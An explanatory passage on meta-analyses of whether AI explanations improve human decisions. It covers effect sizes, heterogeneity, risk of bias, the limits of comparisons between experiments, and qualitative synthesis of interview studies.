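Researchers can also get larger numbers by pooling experiments in a meta-analysis. Because one experiment may measure accuracy and another errors or time, they first convert each result to a common scale. The usual choice for comparing two groups is the standardised mean difference:

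effect size = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation between people

If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an explanation that raises the average by 3 points has an effect size of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. These meta-analyses use a version called Hedges' *g*, which includes a correction for small samples. They then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

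*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27. Both include experiments that compared AI advice with and without explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addressed the broader question of whether people with AI do better than people alone, and better than either people or AI alone, whichever does best. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI.

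| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect sizes | Average effect (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations against AI without | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| Haag | AI with explanations against AI without | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations against no AI | 33 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |
| Haag | AI with explanations against no AI | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
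| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | Person and AI against person alone | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | Person and AI against the better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 98% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | Person and AI against person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 93% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | Person and AI against the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | 94% |

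AI advice with explanations clearly helps people compared with no AI, but most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. Explanations add about 0.09 standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is between one and two more correct answers in 100. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small effect. That is far more than in any experiment described so far, so pooling studies can reveal an effect that single experiments realistically can't.

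Even this small benefit is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poorly described randomisation or selective reporting. The average effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.06). As with Cohen and colleagues' result, the change in statistical significance exaggerates how much the evidence changed. The best estimate is still a small benefit, though the true effect may be zero.

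Explanations can matter even when their average effect is near zero. The last column of the table, I², is the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance differences between samples. Schemmer and colleagues also give a prediction interval, the range in which they expect the true effect in a new setting to fall. For adding explanations to AI advice, it runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so a designer who knows only the average has little idea whether explanations would help or harm users of a particular system.

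### Comparisons within and between experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers and found no significant difference between results with and without explanations. The average gain over people working alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. They suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on other things, such as how to divide work between people and AI.

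That advice goes further than this comparison can support. The results with and without explanations came largely from different experiments, which differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Random assignment makes groups comparable only within an experiment. The estimates of 0.07 and 0.09 are better evidence about explanations because they come from comparing groups in the same experiment.

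The same weakness applies to the newer, more favourable result in *AutoAnalysis*. Across 420 papers on generative AI, people gained more from AI help, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). But they also gained more when the AI alone outperformed them, and experiments with explanations may have used stronger AI systems or tasks that were easier for AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not adjust for how many they made.

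AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. An agent built on a different company's model checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The human checks were also small and were done by the researchers themselves, who call for larger independent audits.

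Pooled effect sizes, like 80 answers from 20 people, may not be independent. One experiment may contribute several effect sizes, for example by comparing three explanation formats with the same control group. If that control group performed badly by chance, all three formats would look good. Both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues therefore use a three-level model, which separates sampling error, variation between results from the same experiment and variation between experiments. The 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 analysis came from 451 experiments, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,955 separate experiments would.

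### One name for different things

How Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment would count in a meta-analysis depends on the definition of an explanation, which no statistical method can settle. Schemmer and colleagues count a statement of the AI's confidence as an explanation, so the participants who corrected 16.2% of mistakes and those who corrected 37.5% would both belong to the explanation group. Haag puts AI advice with a confidence score in the group without explanations, so the same result would count against explanations.

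People can also do different things with written explanations than with highlighted inputs or similar examples. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists experiments with highlighted words, similar images, marked paths through a maze and written reasons, and finds that most of the explanations describe how the AI decided and few help a person check the answer. Haag found no significant difference between lists of influential features, similar examples and counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would have changed the answer. If an explanation's usefulness depends on how easily people can use it to check the answer, sorting explanations by format would put both useful and useless ones in every group.

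A common measure can hide effects as well. The meta-analyses of explanations pooled overall accuracy, and on that measure Cohen and colleagues' two puzzle groups were only 3.5 percentage points apart. Pooling their accuracy would hide the much larger gap in how often they corrected the AI. Schemmer and colleagues lost information from the meal experiment in this way when they entered both kinds of explanation as one condition, although people overruled the AI's mistakes much more often with one than with the other.

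Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They conclude that explainability helps build trust but is not the main factor. As with ratings of fairness and trustworthiness, a generally good impression of the system could have produced some of the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show whether people trusted the systems that deserved it.

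More studies of this kind would not solve the problem. If 100 studies each have a standard error of 0.10 and estimate the same effect, their average has a standard error of 0.01. But if the questionnaire overstates the effect by 0.15 in every study, the average is also 0.15 too high. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that research on explanations still concentrates on trust and reliance and rarely measures how good people's decisions are, so decision quality, the measure that matters most, often has the fewest studies to pool.

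### Bringing interviews and workshops together

Interviews and workshops yield no effect size, so meta-analyses leave them out. Reviewers can't sensibly average the share of bird app users who wanted to learn (14 of 20) and the share of interviewees who lowered a price (26 of 29). Instead, they combine the findings in words, for which there are established methods.

In thematic synthesis, reviewers apply thematic analysis to the findings of published studies instead of to transcripts, then work out what the themes imply for their own question. In meta-ethnography, they compare the main ideas of each study to see where they match, where they conflict and whether a broader idea could account for both.

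The earlier interviews provide a small example. Many Merlin users said they checked individual identifications, while the primary care clinicians said they would decide once whether to trust a tool because they lacked time. These seemingly conflicting accounts would both make sense if people checked single answers when they had time and otherwise relied on a general judgment of the system. The clinicians also wanted explanations when a recommendation surprised them, so the broader idea would have to include surprise as well as time.

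A synthesis can add an idea like this one, which is not stated in either study. The idea is an interpretation, and other reviewers might reach a different one. Reviewers usually work from the quotations and themes that the original researchers chose to publish, so they may never see a remark that contradicts the published material.

Reviewers can still judge how much confidence each finding deserves. They consider how well researchers carried out the studies, how closely the data support the finding, how rich the data are, and how similar the participants are to the people the review is about. The idea about time and surprise would score poorly on several of these criteria because it comes from studying only the users of one app and clinicians at one medical centre.

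When outcomes vary too much to average, reviewers sometimes combine experiments in words instead. In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) coded 107 papers with experiments on explanations. They arranged the findings in a chain from the explanation to people's perceptions, such as trust or mental effort, then to responses, such as reliance, and finally to consequences, such as performance. The chain can show where researchers have studied one link but not the next. It does not give effect sizes, and a link that appears in many papers may still be weak.

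A synthesis of interviews can also improve a later meta-analysis by suggesting what to record about each experiment. For example, reviewers could record whether participants had time to check the AI's answer and whether the explanation gave them something to check it against. They could then see whether explanations helped more in experiments with these features. A new experiment could test any pattern they found by randomly varying both features.
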